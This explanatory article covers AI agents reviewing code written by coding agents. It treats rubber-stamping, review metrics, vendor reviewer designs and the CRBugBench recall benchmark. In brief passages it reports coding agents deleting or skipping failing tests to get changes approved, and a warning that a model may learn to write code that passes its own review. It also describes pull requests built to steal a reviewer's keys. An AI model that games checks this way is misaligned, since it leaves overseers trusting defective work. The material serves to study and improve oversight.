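# AI Review of AI-Written Code and the Detection of Rubber-Stamping

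## How coding agents and reviewing agents work together

In code review, someone other than the author examines source code, usually before it joins the shared version of a project. The main purpose is to find bugs early, but review also spreads knowledge of the code within a team. For decades people did both the writing and the reviewing, but now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system built on a large language model that writes or edits code over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a terminal. The reviewer may also be an AI system. A reviewing agent inspects code it was not asked to write, reports faults, and may decide whether the project should accept the code. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic code review" for autonomous agents that comment on code in this way.

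Teams add a reviewing agent because people cannot read code as fast as coding agents produce it. But the reviewing agent may approve work without checking it, which engineers call rubber-stamping. Its approvals then look just like those of a careful reviewer who received good code.

Coding agents and reviewing agents largely follow a code review procedure that predates them. In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced the formal inspection, a meeting in which people with assigned roles went through code against a checklist. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace how e-mailed patches and then web tools replaced the meeting, and how GitHub, which launched in 2008, popularised the pull request. By the 2010s most projects ran automated tests first and required explicit approval before a change entered the main version.

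### One change from task to merge

In a hypothetical example, an online shop shows each customer's past orders in one long list, and the project's owner asks a coding agent to split the list into pages of twenty. The agent finds the file that builds the list, edits it, and adds a short function that calculates how many pages a customer needs. It then writes a test with 45 orders, which should fill three pages, and runs it in the terminal, where it passes.

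The agent then opens a pull request, a formal request to merge its edits (together called the change) into the main version of the project. The pull request shows the change as a diff, a list of the edited lines, under a title and description that the agent also wrote. On most projects, a server then builds the program and runs all the tests, so that reviewers don't spend time on code that doesn't start. In this example, everything passes again.

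The new function still has a bug. It divides the number of orders by twenty, drops the remainder and adds one. This gives the correct three pages for 45 orders, but it also gives three pages for 40 orders, and the last one is empty. No test covers an exact multiple of twenty.

The pull request also triggers the reviewing agent, which reads the diff, perhaps opens neighbouring files, and writes a finding for each fault it reports. Its only finding here is that the page count is too high whenever the number of orders divides evenly by twenty. The agent then gives a verdict on the whole change, either approve or reject. Here it rejects the change, which GitHub labels "request changes". This is the first-pass verdict because it applies to the change as first submitted.

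The coding agent takes the finding as a new instruction, rounds the division up, adds a test with 40 orders and submits the revision. The reviewing agent runs again and approves it. People have followed the same loop for years. *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022) describes it in six steps, from assigning a task to merging the code, with feedback and revision repeating until the reviewer is satisfied. A reviewing agent accepts every request, so the process no longer includes the step in which a reviewer may decline for lack of time and the request goes to a colleague.

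The loop is also the reason to count first-pass verdicts. Nearly every change is eventually approved unless its author abandons it, so final verdicts would look much the same for a strict reviewer and a lax one.

The last step is the merge, which puts the change into the main version. A person may look over the diff and the findings and then merge it, or a rule may merge it automatically, for instance if the tests pass and it has one approval. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends running GitHub's own reviewing agent first, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for a human reading. In Kerner (2026), *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, Harjot Gill, who heads the AI review company CodeRabbit, says that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without a human review.

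Suppose the change contained another bug. The new page takes a customer number from the web address but never checks that it belongs to the logged-in user. No test covers this, and the reviewing agent misses it on both passes. Weeks after the merge, a customer reports seeing a stranger's orders. A bug like this, discovered after the change containing it was approved, is called an escaped defect.

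### What goes wrong in AI-written code

GitHub's guide lists both bugs in the example among errors that compile and pass every test. It also warns of agents that delete or skip a failing test to get a change through, and of agents that write a new helper function because they overlooked an existing one.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025; since extended to June 2026) sorts the bugs in 126 studies into six categories. The two most common are functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, and stability bugs, which make it unreliable, slow or hard to maintain. Faulty logic or misuse of a library can cause functional bugs. In one example of a stability bug, the code swaps two elements of a list without handling positions outside the list. Syntax errors are a separate category, but a compiler or interpreter usually reports them before review. The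 ranking is a weak guide to current agents, since many of the studies used short programming exercises and several of the printed examples come from models as old as Codex and GPT-3.5.

According to a New Relic survey about code in commercial use, summarised in Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026), the weak spots are unusual inputs, concurrent operations, outdated library calls and complicated state changes. New Relic sells software for monitoring programs after release, so it benefits from the idea that review misses such faults. Still, the list fits the other two sources. The code tends to read well and to work on the inputs its author had in mind.

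### The four outcomes of a review

A change is defective if it contains a fault serious enough to justify rejection, and sound otherwise. The reviewing agent either approves or rejects each change. Suppose coding agents submit 100 changes, 20 of them defective, and the reviewing agent rejects 70% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones. These round figures are hypothetical.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
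|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Defective | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Four rates follow from the table.

- The defect rate, *p*, is the share of submitted changes that are defective: 20/100, or 20%.
- The catch rate, *s*, is the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects: 14/20, or 70%.
- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects: 8/80, or 10%.
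- The approval rate is the share of all reviewed changes that the reviewer approves: 78/100, or 78%.

This reviewer reduces the share of defective changes entering the project from 20% to just under 8% (6 of 78 approved changes), but it also rejects eight sound changes. A team sees only the bottom row of the table, 78 approvals and 22 rejections. To fill in the rest, it would have to know which changes were sound, which is what it wanted the reviewer to find out.

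Recall and precision measure the reviewer's findings rather than its verdicts, so they can't be calculated from the table alone. Suppose that each defective change contains exactly one known bug, and that the reviewer writes 26 findings across the 100 changes, 13 of them correct and each about a different bug. Recall is the share of known bugs that appear among the findings, whatever the verdict, which here is 13 of 20, or 65%. Precision is the share of findings that are real faults, which is 13 of 26, or 50%. Recall is lower than the catch rate here because a reviewer can miss the real bug in a defective change but reject the change over an imaginary one, which the table still counts as a success. A reviewer may also mention a serious bug as a minor remark and approve the change, which raises recall but not the catch rate.

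### Rubber-stamping and honest failure

The six defective changes that got through are little evidence of whether the reviewer checked the code. It may have traced the code, tried some inputs and missed a bug that appears only when two customers order at the same instant, which would be an honest failure. Or it may have approved the changes without checking them.

Rubber-stamping means approving changes without checking them, so the verdict hardly depends on whether the change is sound. In the notation above, *s* and *f* are both low and nearly equal. The simplest case is a reviewer that approves all 100 changes, including the 20 defective ones. A less obvious case is a reviewer that rejects one change in twenty at random. On average it rejects four sound changes and one defective one. It does stop some bugs, but its verdicts carry no information about which changes are sound. A weak reviewer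 that does check, with a catch rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, lets 14 defective changes through, but its rejections are still evidence of a defect.

The definition depends on the verdict rather than on how diligent the review looks, because a language model can produce paragraphs of plausible analysis and then approve whatever it was given. A reviewer can also be inconsistent. It might check error handling carefully but approve everything that involves permissions without scrutiny.

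A reviewer that checks the code but misses problems may need a stronger model or more of the surrounding code. Those changes may not help a reviewer that has stopped checking, because it may already have a capable enough model and enough context.

Human reviewers rubber-stamped code long before AI. This is called a "looks good to me" review, after the phrase that reviewers post with a quick approval. Doğan and Tüzün include it in their catalogue of bad review practices and give three likely causes: the reviewer does not know the code, is too busy but cannot refuse the request, or does not pay attention. All 32 experienced practitioners in their survey accepted the definition, and 31 rated the practice at least 3 out of 5 for seriousness.

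Doğan and Tüzün counted other bad practices across 226,292 reviews in eight open-source projects, but did not count rubber-stamping. Survey respondents doubted that anyone could detect it accurately. One said he sometimes finds nothing wrong with a change and approves it at once, which is correct but looks the same as negligence in the review record. Every approval by a reviewing agent is ambiguous in the same way.

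Reading whole reviews by hand helps a little more. In *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review*, Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues randomly selected 100 reviews from OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, and had three people separately inspect each one for several bad practices. They judged 14 reviews shallow, for example because the comments dealt only with style or because a complex change had no comments on specific lines. They found low participation, such as few or very short comments, in 32. Agreement on shallowness was good but lower than for most of the other practices, which the researchers attributed to the judgement being subjective. A shallow review is probably a rubber stamp, but not certainly, since a reviewer may read closely and write little.

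One practice that Doğan and Tüzün counted, merging code without review by anyone but its author, has a close counterpart among agents. It occurred in about 35% of the merged changes. The share was 4% at Qt, whose guidelines tell developers not to approve their own changes, and 60% at LibreOffice, where core developers may do so.

### How common the arrangement is

Agents now routinely review code written by agents. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its platform involve an agent. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, describes a boom in dedicated review tools such as CodeRabbit and Greptile, alongside the reviewers built into coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

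The most direct figure comes from a LeadDev survey that Kerner reported in November 2026, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate reviewer and profits both from the belief that review is overloaded and from unease about agents that grade their own work. The figure, as reported, also does not distinguish a second run of the same agent from a review by a different one.

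In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. It is unclear how much protection this provides, since 58% said that reviewers understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said that reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. When an AI review tool flags a problem, 74% always or usually have a person verify it. This weeds out false alarms but doesn't catch bugs that the tool failed to flag.

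Adding human reviewers does not visibly change how often coding agents' pull requests are merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 such pull requests from May to July 2025 by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology. Pull requests with a single human reviewer were merged in 81.2% of cases, and those with several people involved in 80.3%. These rates are hard to interpret because lone developers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled repairs, and because the data don't include later bug fixes or reversals.

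Few organisations could supply that missing half for their own code. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, and 24% said their organisations track no review metrics at all.

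## What a reviewing agent sees, does and returns

The reviewing agent in the online-shop example read the diff, wrote one finding and gave a verdict. Real reviewers differ at each of these steps. Some see only the edited lines, while others can open the whole project and run it. Some can block a merge, and others only leave comments. These choices determine which bugs a reviewer can find and how much a team can learn from a review without findings.

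OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains most of the design choices. The work drew on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2024 to criticise short pieces of code from ChatGPT. To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in review (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They then ranked several critiques of the same code, which was easier because they knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported far more imaginary bugs and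 trivia, and it could not open other files. The Codex reviewer can use tools and has access to the repository (the project's full set of files), and OpenAI set explicit targets for its precision and speed.

### The diff, the repository and the task

Most earlier AI reviewers received only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. This gives the fastest review, but the reviewer cannot identify some bugs from the diff alone. The shop's diff shows that the new page takes a customer number from the web address. That is dangerous unless another file compares the number with the logged-in user before the page loads. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether this check exists, so it may overlook a missing check or report one as missing when it exists two files away. Access to the repository can therefore raise both recall and precision.

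Some of the context isn't in the repository either. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a one-line cleanup that renames a notification. The change compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. OpenAI therefore lets teams record this kind of context as rules in a file named AGENTS.md, which the reviewer reads alongside the code. In OpenAI's own test suite, reviewers with the rules reported 98% of the required findings, against 58.3% for the control. This is good evidence that the reviewer follows a rule once someone has written it. Srikanth gives no matching figure for false alarms, but he notes that broad rules can easily create noise and that short rules for specific parts of the code work better.

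The reviewer also needs to know what the change is for. For example, a page of twenty orders is wrong if the owner asked for fifty. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the Codex reviewer compares the stated intent of a pull request with its diff. But developers often state little, and Trębacz says in her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer still has to guess what they wanted. A team that copies the sample prompt from OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a recipe for running the reviewer on a team's own servers, gives the reviewer the names of the changed files and the diff but not the pull request's title and description.

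A coding agent's description of its own change may mix the task (split the list of orders into pages) with a claim about the result (the page count is right for any number of orders). The reviewer needs the task, but the claim may steer it towards approval. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, recommends a fresh reviewer that receives the instructions, the acceptance criteria, the diff and the current code, but not the author's diagnosis or transcript. Withholding these is meant to prevent anchoring, because a reviewer that starts from a plausible diagnosis may check only whether the fix matches it, not whether the diagnosis is right. The slides present this as good practice and report no experiment.

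An author's account does less harm if it contains something the reviewer can check. *Automated Code Review*, from the coding-agent maker OpenHands, describes an option that lets the reviewer require the description to include a section of evidence that the change works end to end. The author may still have chosen only favourable evidence, as with the shop's test of 45 orders, so the reviewer gains more if it can run the program itself.

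### Reading, running and editing

A reviewer that can only read must predict what the code will do. If it can also run the code, it can create a customer with 40 orders and look at the third page.

OpenAI tested the effect of giving a reviewer both repository access and the ability to run code. It collected recent commits from popular open-source projects and had different AI reviewers comment on them. Experienced software engineers then rated the comments for correctness and importance. GPT-5 with a default prompt and only the diff made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and code execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for review, did better still, making fewer wrong or unimportant comments.

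The result supports letting a reviewer both read more files and run tests, but it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The engineers also rated only the comments and didn't assess which bugs the reviewers missed, so the evaluation tests precision more directly than recall. It reflects recall only through the number of important comments.

Even the ratings of correctness are uncertain. Trębacz says very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had the same trouble with her own old code, where she sometimes dismissed a comment, then discovered after an hour of work that Codex was right. If the paid engineers also dismissed correct comments, the reviewer's precision is higher than their ratings suggest.

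OpenHands divides the work between two agents, a code reviewer that reads the diff and a quality assurance (QA) agent that runs the software (Wang and Smith, 2026, *The Verification Stack*). The code reviewer follows a checklist of ten scenarios. It starts with poor choices of data structure, then covers security and correctness, gaps in the tests, and risky dependencies.

The QA agent reads the diff and description to decide which parts of the program to test, then installs and builds the project. It uses the changed feature as a customer would, such as by opening pages in a browser or sending requests to the server. It then posts a verdict with the commands it ran, their output and screenshots. In the shop example, it would find the empty page if it tried a customer whose number of orders is a multiple of twenty.

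This arrangement produces evidence that a person can check quickly. For example, a screenshot of an empty page confirms the fault faster than a paragraph of reasoning about remainders. If several different attempts to run the software fail, the QA agent is supposed to report what it could not verify, so that nobody mistakes a failed check for a successful one. The diff reviewer is still needed for faults that ordinary use rarely reveals, such as a password written into the code.

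Wang and Smith's results from six months of use cover only the code reviewer, so the QA agent's contribution is unknown. Their precision measure is also a poor guide to whether a reviewer is checking anything. An AI judge determines what share of the reviewer's suggestions ended up in the merged code. A pull request with no suggestions receives a perfect score, so a reviewer that never commented would reach 100%. Such a reviewer would do badly on their recall measure, because it would have contributed none of the suggestions that pull request authors adopted.

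Running code also creates a security risk, because a stranger's pull request may contain code that steals the reviewer's access keys. OpenHands warns of this attack and tries to prevent the agent from accessing its keys directly.

Designers are more cautious about letting the reviewer edit the change. OpenAI's recipe gives the reviewer read-only access, and the UT Austin slides reserve all editing for the author. If the reviewer edits the change, those edits need review too. The slides also recommend recording the exact diff for each round. The author's files can change while the review runs, and a verdict is of little use if nobody knows which version it applies to.

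### When a finding is worth reporting

A team can tell a reviewer to assess a change or to try to refute it. OpenAI's sample prompt takes the first approach. It tells the model to act as a reviewer of another engineer's change, list actionable problems, and then judge whether the change is correct. An adversarial prompt tells the model to assume that the change is broken and to look for proof.

A model that assesses the shop's page-count formula may try 45 orders, get three pages and agree with the author, but one that tries to break it has to propose edge cases, such as 0, 20 and 21 orders, and would find that 20 orders produce an empty second page. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this kind of checking can take less effort than writing code, because a few well-chosen guesses may be enough to show that a change is wrong, whereas writing a correct change can take a broad search.

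A model told to find a fault may also report one that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a reviewer built on the company's Claude models, describes a filter for these false reports. Several agents look for different kinds of bug, and another step checks each candidate against the code's actual behaviour before anything reaches the author.

The reviewer must then decide which of its suspicions to report. Trębacz and colleagues want a finding to be worth more than the trouble it causes, and they express its value as follows:

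*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. Somebody has to verify every finding, so the effort of verification counts whether or not the finding is right. The last term covers the further damage from a wrong finding, such as a needless edit or a loss of trust.

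Suppose the reviewer has two possible findings about the shop. It assigns a fairly high probability to the page letting customers see each other's orders, and a low probability to the new helper function duplicating an existing one. The figures below are invented, and losses are measured in minutes of an engineer's time.

| | Missing permission check | Possible duplicate function |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
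| Cost saved if correct | 600 | 20 |
| Cost of human verification | 15 | 10 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 30 | 30 |
| Value | 480 − 15 − 6 = 459 | 6 − 10 − 21 = −25 |

The reviewer should report the missing permission check but not the duplicate function. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting, which is (verification + false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + false alarm). This is 45/630, or about 7%, for the permission check and 40/50, or 80%, for the duplicate function. A severe bug can therefore be worth reporting even when the reviewer is probably wrong, but a minor one is worth reporting only when the reviewer is fairly sure. Some correct findings aren't worth reporting, such as Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

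The formula describes what OpenAI wants from its reviewer, and nothing in the account suggests that the model calculates it for each finding. OpenAI adjusts the reviewer through training and instructions. As it loosened the instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible, the same model gained recall and lost precision. CriticGPT showed the same trade-off, since critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. Better models can still improve on both measures, as GPT-5.1-Codex did over GPT-5.

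OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches nothing. On GitHub, OpenAI's reviewer flags only problems in its two highest priority classes, P0 and P1, according to *Codex code review in GitHub*. Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the user of its local review command. The lowest effort setting reports only the findings the reviewer is most confident in, and higher settings give broader coverage.

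This makes a review without findings harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have found nothing or may have withheld suspicions that fell below its threshold. If a team tells its reviewer to report only severe faults, the team will probably see more reviews without findings, even though the reviewer checks the code the same way.

The best threshold also depends on who reads the findings. If a coding agent can verify them with little effort, the formula gives a threshold that lets more of them through. But if the agent acts on every finding without checking it, a false alarm does more harm, because it can lead the agent to break working code.

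OpenAI has different priorities for the automated checks that score a coding model's work during training. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, because no developer has to read them and a missed bug may lead to the model being rewarded for faulty code. These checks can also use extra information about the task to test whether the model followed its instructions exactly. A shipped reviewer often has to work from incomplete specifications and unwritten conventions, and must avoid claiming to know what the developer wanted.

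Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker both to train coding models and to review code for developers could fail at both jobs. The training checker's false alarms would annoy developers. A coding model that learned to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder. OpenAI therefore trains the reviewer as a separate task, although the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model. Trębacz warns that, under this arrangement, the model may learn to write code that gets past its own review.

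### Findings, verdicts and rewrites

In OpenAI's recipe, each finding has a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reviewer then returns a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with its own confidence. The format does not tie the verdict to the findings, so a reviewer could describe a serious bug and still return "patch is correct".

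Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks a pull request. It ranks each finding as an important problem, a minor "nit" or a bug that existed before the change. A team that wants an approval rate has to define approval itself, perhaps as a review with no important findings. It also has to check for reviews that never finished, because a script that counts every change without findings as approved would include them. The reviewer sends GitHub the same neutral result whether it found bugs, found nothing or timed out, and only the title and details differ.

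Other reviewers give a formal verdict, but the team's settings influence it. Elastic's *PR Review* describes an agent that approves, requests changes or only comments, depending on an intensity level the team chooses. Two projects could therefore have quite different approval rates with the same reviewer and similar code.

Under OpenHands's sample guidelines, the reviewer should approve certain kinds of change, including those that edit only documentation or only tests. Teams can rewrite these rules, but the one about tests looks risky for AI-written code, because an agent could delete a failing test and the change would qualify for approval. Approvals made under rules like this also give little evidence of how closely the reviewer read the code.

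A reviewer may instead return corrected code. Codex does this on GitHub when someone asks it to fix a finding, and Anthropic's local command has an option to apply its findings directly to the developer's files. This saves a round of revision but makes the review harder to audit, because the reader has to infer the problem from a second diff instead of reading an explanation in a finding.

### From advice to automatic merging

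Both OpenAI and Anthropic present their reviewers as advisers by default. Srikanth writes that hard enforcement still comes from tests, required approvals and branch protections (rules that stop a merge until certain conditions hold). Anthropic also publishes a machine-readable count of findings by severity, which a team can use to build its own block on merging. Blocking changes the values in OpenAI's formula, because a false alarm then holds up a sound change until someone overrides it, whereas an author can ignore mistaken advice. A reviewer that can block merges should therefore need more confidence before it reports a minor fault.

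People can also start treating a reviewer's advice as approval without anyone changing a setting. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have begun to rely on the reviewer to verify code, and may assume that its thumbs-up means the code is safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors how often problems still get through, and she does not think the effect has been large so far.

In OpenHands, each review ends with a verdict and a risk rating of low, medium or high. High-risk changes go to a human architect instead of merging automatically. This reserves people's time for the changes that seem to need it. But if the reviewing agent underestimates a change's risk, it can both miss a bug and prevent the human review that might have caught it.

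One team at OpenAI has automated nearly all of its code review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product written entirely by Codex, with about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests in five months. The team directing the work grew from three engineers to seven. Codex reviews each change it makes, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until all the reviewing agents approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and Codex often merges its own work.

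Lopopolo defends having few checks before merging by arguing that agents produce code much faster than people can read it, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with less output, and that other teams should not expect similar results without a similar investment in tests and tools. The argument works best for mistakes that someone notices quickly and can reverse. It is weaker for the shop's permission bug, because fixing the code later can't undo the exposure of a customer's orders.

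A loop that continues until every reviewer is satisfied has another weakness. It can end only in approval, whether the author has fixed the problem or the reviewer has given up on a valid objection. The UT Austin slides recommend a limit on the number of rounds. The author must answer every numbered finding with a fix or evidence against it, and the reviewer checks that evidence in the next round. If a serious disagreement remains at the limit, the change stays unapproved and the exact point in dispute goes to a person.

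## How many bugs reviewing agents catch

Measuring recall requires changes whose bugs are already known. Many earlier benchmarks used human reviewers' comments as the answer key and scored an AI reviewer on how well its comments matched. But human comments include nitpicks, and people overlook bugs, so an AI reviewer could lose points for reporting a real bug that nobody had mentioned. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that developers had confirmed by fixing them. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, wanted to know whether reviewing agents are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, a project in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

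### From a fixed bug to a test

Half of the open-source tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before the merge. To find these bugs, the team started with about 1.4 million comment threads on 304,601 merged pull requests. It discarded comments from bots, comments from the change's own author, and comments that developers had rejected. It then drew a sample spread over each project's history and used a language model to remove remarks about style, naming and other matters that aren't bugs, which left 865 bugs.

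The other half contain a bug that escaped review. To find these, the team started with later pull requests that fixed a reported problem. They used the version history to trace each fix back to the change that last touched the lines it deleted or altered, since those lines are probably the faulty ones. This method can pick the wrong change, such as a tidy-up that moved a line already containing the bug. A language model therefore checked whether each earlier change had introduced the bug. After all the filters, 689 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing changes remained.

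The team built 1,000 tasks from these, 500 of each kind, covering 98 popular GitHub projects and five programming languages. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected. A few tasks are therefore probably impossible, and a perfect reviewer would score slightly below 100%. The team used the same method to build 800 more tasks from two proprietary repositories at one large company. Those repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects.

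In each task, the reviewing agent receives the project as it stood before the change, the diff, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It can open files and run code, and it writes a list of findings with the most severe first. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash then each judge whether any finding matches the known bug, and the majority decides. On 40 reviews that people also labelled, the panel agreed almost perfectly with the human labels. The main score is recall within the top five findings, because developers will read only a limited number.

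### Recall on open-source and proprietary code

Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, reached 47.7%. The table shows five of the ten models tested on the open-source tasks. The last three columns are averages across the two kinds of task.

| Model | Recall in top five, bugs found before merge | Recall in top five, bugs found after merge | Recall in top five, average | Recall in first finding | Findings per review | Cost per review |
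|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 37% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |

Opus 5 catches many more bugs than Opus 4.6, but the size of the improvement depends on how many findings a developer reads. The gap is 24 percentage points if the first five findings count and 6 if only the first does. Opus 4.6 wrote about two findings per review, so it rarely reached five, while Opus 5 wrote about six. Much of the gain therefore comes from Opus 5 reporting more findings. That is a real improvement if the additional findings are mostly correct, but CRBugBench cannot count the wrong ones.

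Every model did worse on the bugs found after merge, which is unsurprising because the projects' own review had already missed them. Opus 5 still flagged nearly two-thirds of them.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They built the benchmark so that human reviewers had caught every bug in one half and none in the other, which gives people 50%, and Opus 5 adds 64.2% of the half they missed. The researchers found the two kinds of bug in almost equal numbers, but those numbers also depend on their filters, so the 50% is at best a rough guide to how many bugs human reviewers catch. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

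On the proprietary tasks, performance fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 22.8% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. More of the proprietary bugs required knowledge of the project or evidence from running it. But this difference explains only about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that large companies' code also depends on specialist knowledge that isn't in the models' training data. A company with a large private codebase can therefore expect lower recall than the open-source results suggest.

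### Which bugs and changes are harder

Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the reviews to see what makes a bug hard to catch. For each feature of a change or bug, the model estimates an odds ratio, which shows how that feature relates to the odds of detection when the others are held constant. A bug with a 60% chance of detection has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 would halve the odds to 0.75, a 43% chance. The last column below applies each ratio to a hypothetical bug that starts at 60%.

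| Feature | Odds ratio | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 74% |
| The change mixes more kinds of file, such as code, tests and settings | 0.795 | 54% |
| The diff is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.591 | 47% |
| The change is a bug fix rather than a new feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| The bug affects usability rather than function | 0.454 | 41% |

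Neither programming language nor repository size had a significant effect once the model accounted for the other features, so repository size alone probably doesn't explain the drop on proprietary code.

The result for bug fixes is less intuitive than the others. Yang and colleagues suspect that a reviewer focuses on whether the fix works and neglects what else the change might break. The regression shows only an association, so it can't confirm this. A team can still use the results, because it knows before the review whether a change is large, mixed or a bug fix, though not whether a bug will be visible in the diff.

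People and agents also tend to catch different bugs. Human reviewers had 2.7 times agents' odds of catching maintainability problems, but did worse than agents on severe bugs and reliability problems. A project that relied only on agents for review might therefore prevent more crashes but become harder to maintain.

### Where a review goes wrong

To catch a bug, a reviewer has to open the faulty file, notice something there and diagnose it correctly. Across six of the strongest models, reviewers opened the file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In almost a quarter of runs, then, the reviewer commented on the right file but missed the known bug. Opus 5 did better at the last two steps, reporting something about the file in 91.9% of runs and identifying the bug in 75%.

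In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers automatically, every model accepted a faulty condition as correct. A code comment and the pull request's description both accurately stated what the author intended the condition to do, but the code did something else. This resembles agreeableness bias, a model's tendency when judging to accept invalid work along with valid work, except that here the models had also read a specific false assurance about the code.

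Existing code can mislead a reviewer too. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the same file against it.

Running the code could expose such errors, because a false comment doesn't change a program's output. But the agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this sometimes helped. In one task from GitExtensions, a desktop program for managing code versions, Opus installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that the finished program lacked a required file. Its runs were also longer, with a median of 35 steps against 17 for Sol.

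In another task, involving a video-downloading program, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the changed code on them. The researchers had restricted internet access to stop agents from looking up the answers, but the restriction was evidently incomplete. An AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.

### What more effort, better prompts and more agents add

A team that wants higher recall can pay for more computation. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, but each review cost 23 times as much.

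Changing the prompt was much cheaper. The standard prompt told the model to report only important findings, and Yang and colleagues replaced it with one that asked for a comprehensive list, still ranked by severity. They also tried several ways of using multiple agents. The table compares these options for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a single standard review as the baseline.

| Set-up | Change in top-five recall (percentage points) | Cost relative to baseline |
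|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive prompt | +5.3 | 0.9 times |
| A second agent improves the first review | +2.2 | 2.1 times |
| An agent merges three reviews from the same model | +3.5 | 3.6 times |
| An agent merges five reviews from the same model | +4.7 | 5.5 times |
| An agent merges three reviews from different models | +2.5 | 3.5 times |
| A lead agent assigns parts of the review to others | +1.2 | 3.6 times |

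The prompt beat every arrangement of several agents and cost slightly less than the baseline. It probably worked by lowering Sol's threshold for reporting a suspicion. Sol's lists grew by about half, and some of the additions may have been false.

Three reviews from different models did no better than three from the same model. The different models may have missed many of the same bugs, or the agent that merged the reviews may have dropped some correct findings. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. A weak model is a less likely cause, because the three models had similar recall on their own.

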